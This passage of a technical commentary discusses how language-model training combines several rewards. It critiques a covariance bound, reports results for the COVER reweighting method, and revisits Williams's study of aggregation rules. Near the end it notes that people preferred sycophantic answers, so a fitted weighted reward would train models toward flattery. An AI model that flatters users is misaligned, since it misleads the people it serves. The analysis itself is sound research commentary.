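$$\mu=\frac1{2B}\Big(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\sigma_{\max}\Big).$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability the policy assigns to the best response, $s^*$ is that response's score and $B$ is the largest possible score. $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how much the network's outputs can change when its parameters change, and $\gamma$ is larger when the tokens of a response push the parameters in similar directions. On this account, some models start with a low probability of the best response or with gradients that cancel, and training them can settle at a solution that favours the easy objectives.

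The formula cannot support this account, because its assumptions make $\mu$ negative. One assumption caps the probability of every token at $1-\epsilon$ for any policy not yet optimal. A response of $L$ tokens therefore has probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$, so the odds $p^*/(1-p^*)$ are at most $1/(L\epsilon)$. The factor $\gamma$ is at most about $\sqrt L\,\epsilon\,\sigma_{\max}$. The first term in the brackets is therefore at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt L$, which is always smaller than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. When $\mu$ is negative, the inequality holds for any function, so it guarantees nothing about either model.

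Lu and Jiang did not measure $\mu$ on the two models either, because computing the required terms would take too much computation. They describe the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. They add that even a favourable $\mu$ would ensure only that the combined score converges, and that a single reward could still fall.

A simpler explanation may be that accuracy falls when the moving brevity target leaves too little room for the reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, interference occurred only in the run where responses shrank to about 210 tokens, and accuracy in that run fell by 0.20 from its peak. Among the larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base ended with responses of about 650 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with responses of about 100 tokens. Of these, Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on algebra problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Base's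 fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on MATH-500. This explanation doesn't account for why Qwen3 shortens its answers less than the other models. A test with a fixed length target would help separate the two explanations.

### COVER

Although the covariance law misses some declines, Lu and Jiang use it to adjust the weights during training. Their method, COVER, starts from equal weights and does the following after each update:

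1. For each objective, compute the covariance between its reward and the weight that each response had in the policy update. Average this over the prompts in the batch.
2. Combine the result with earlier batches in a moving average, in which the new batch counts for 10%.
3. If the moving average is below a chosen target, add 0.05 times the shortfall to the logarithm of the objective's weight. Otherwise leave the weight unchanged.

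COVER gives more weight to an objective that has stopped improving, whether or not its reward is the lowest, so it can also raise the weight of an objective that has levelled off near its maximum. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, COVER kept raising the weight of accuracy after it had levelled off above 0.8. This did little harm, since accuracy ended at 0.830, compared with 0.848 for fixed weights, and brevity was higher.

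On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the results for different accuracy targets, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Accuracy target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
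| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

At the highest target, 0.40, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435 and the drop from the peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, but responses got longer. The gain in final accuracy is about 2.5 standard errors, but this target was the best of the six tested. At 0.15, the value in the paper's list of settings, COVER did no better than fixed weights. A single longer run had looked much better, with a drop of only 0.04.

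The moving average never reached the targets of 0.20 and above, so COVER raised the weight of accuracy at every step. At those targets it works as a schedule that gradually moves weight to accuracy, and a developer might get the same result by choosing a larger fixed weight. Lu and Jiang tested this only on IFEval, where fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave a score of 0.676 for instructions followed, compared with 0.714 for COVER. This suggests that the timing of the weight changes helped. COVER's lowest reward on that test was also 0.714, about the same as for Dynamic.

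COVER has difficulty with sudden failures. During training on news summarization, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05, with or without COVER. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised the weight on coverage only from 33% to 35%. The best target also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449. With a target of 0.40, accuracy had dropped to 0.160 by step 210, below the 0.307 for fixed weights. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of others.

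### When the choice of rule makes no difference

These differences contrast with the 2024 study by Williams, in which seven rules, including the minimum and a soft minimum, produced policies of about the same quality. That study split human preferences into about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each principle, and a separate preference model learned from each set of comparisons.

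Before training a policy, Williams checked how often each rule's combined score agreed with human choices on a test set. All the rules agreed with people about equally often, and all beat a single preference model trained on general principles. The benefit came from splitting the preferences into principles. Williams notes that Bakker and colleagues also found in 2022 that different ways of combining people's preferences gave similar results in practice.

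The covariance law is one possible explanation. If every pair of rewards has a positive covariance, any set of non-negative weights improves all of them to first order, so the weights affect only how fast each one rises. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated. The main exception was sycophancy, which was only weakly correlated with the rest. It was also the only principle to get a negative weight when Williams fitted the weighted sum to human choices. People in that dataset slightly preferred the more sycophantic answers. A weighted sum fitted to the data would reward sycophancy, whereas a minimum rule would discourage it, because a low score on any principle counts as a fault. A single win rate for overall quality could easily fail to show that difference.

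In Lu and Jiang's tests, by contrast, brevity conflicted directly with accuracy or helpfulness, and the choice of rule changed the results considerably. A developer could check for such conflicts before choosing a rule by sampling several responses to each prompt and computing the covariances between their rewards. The developer would have to keep checking during training, because the covariances depend on the current policy and can change sign.

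This comparison provides little evidence of how developers of released models combine rewards. Lu and Jiang describe using fixed or changing weights as common practice. For fixed weights, they cite the technical report on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They give no example of a released model trained with a max-min objective, so their survey of methods doesn't show whether any developer uses one outside research.
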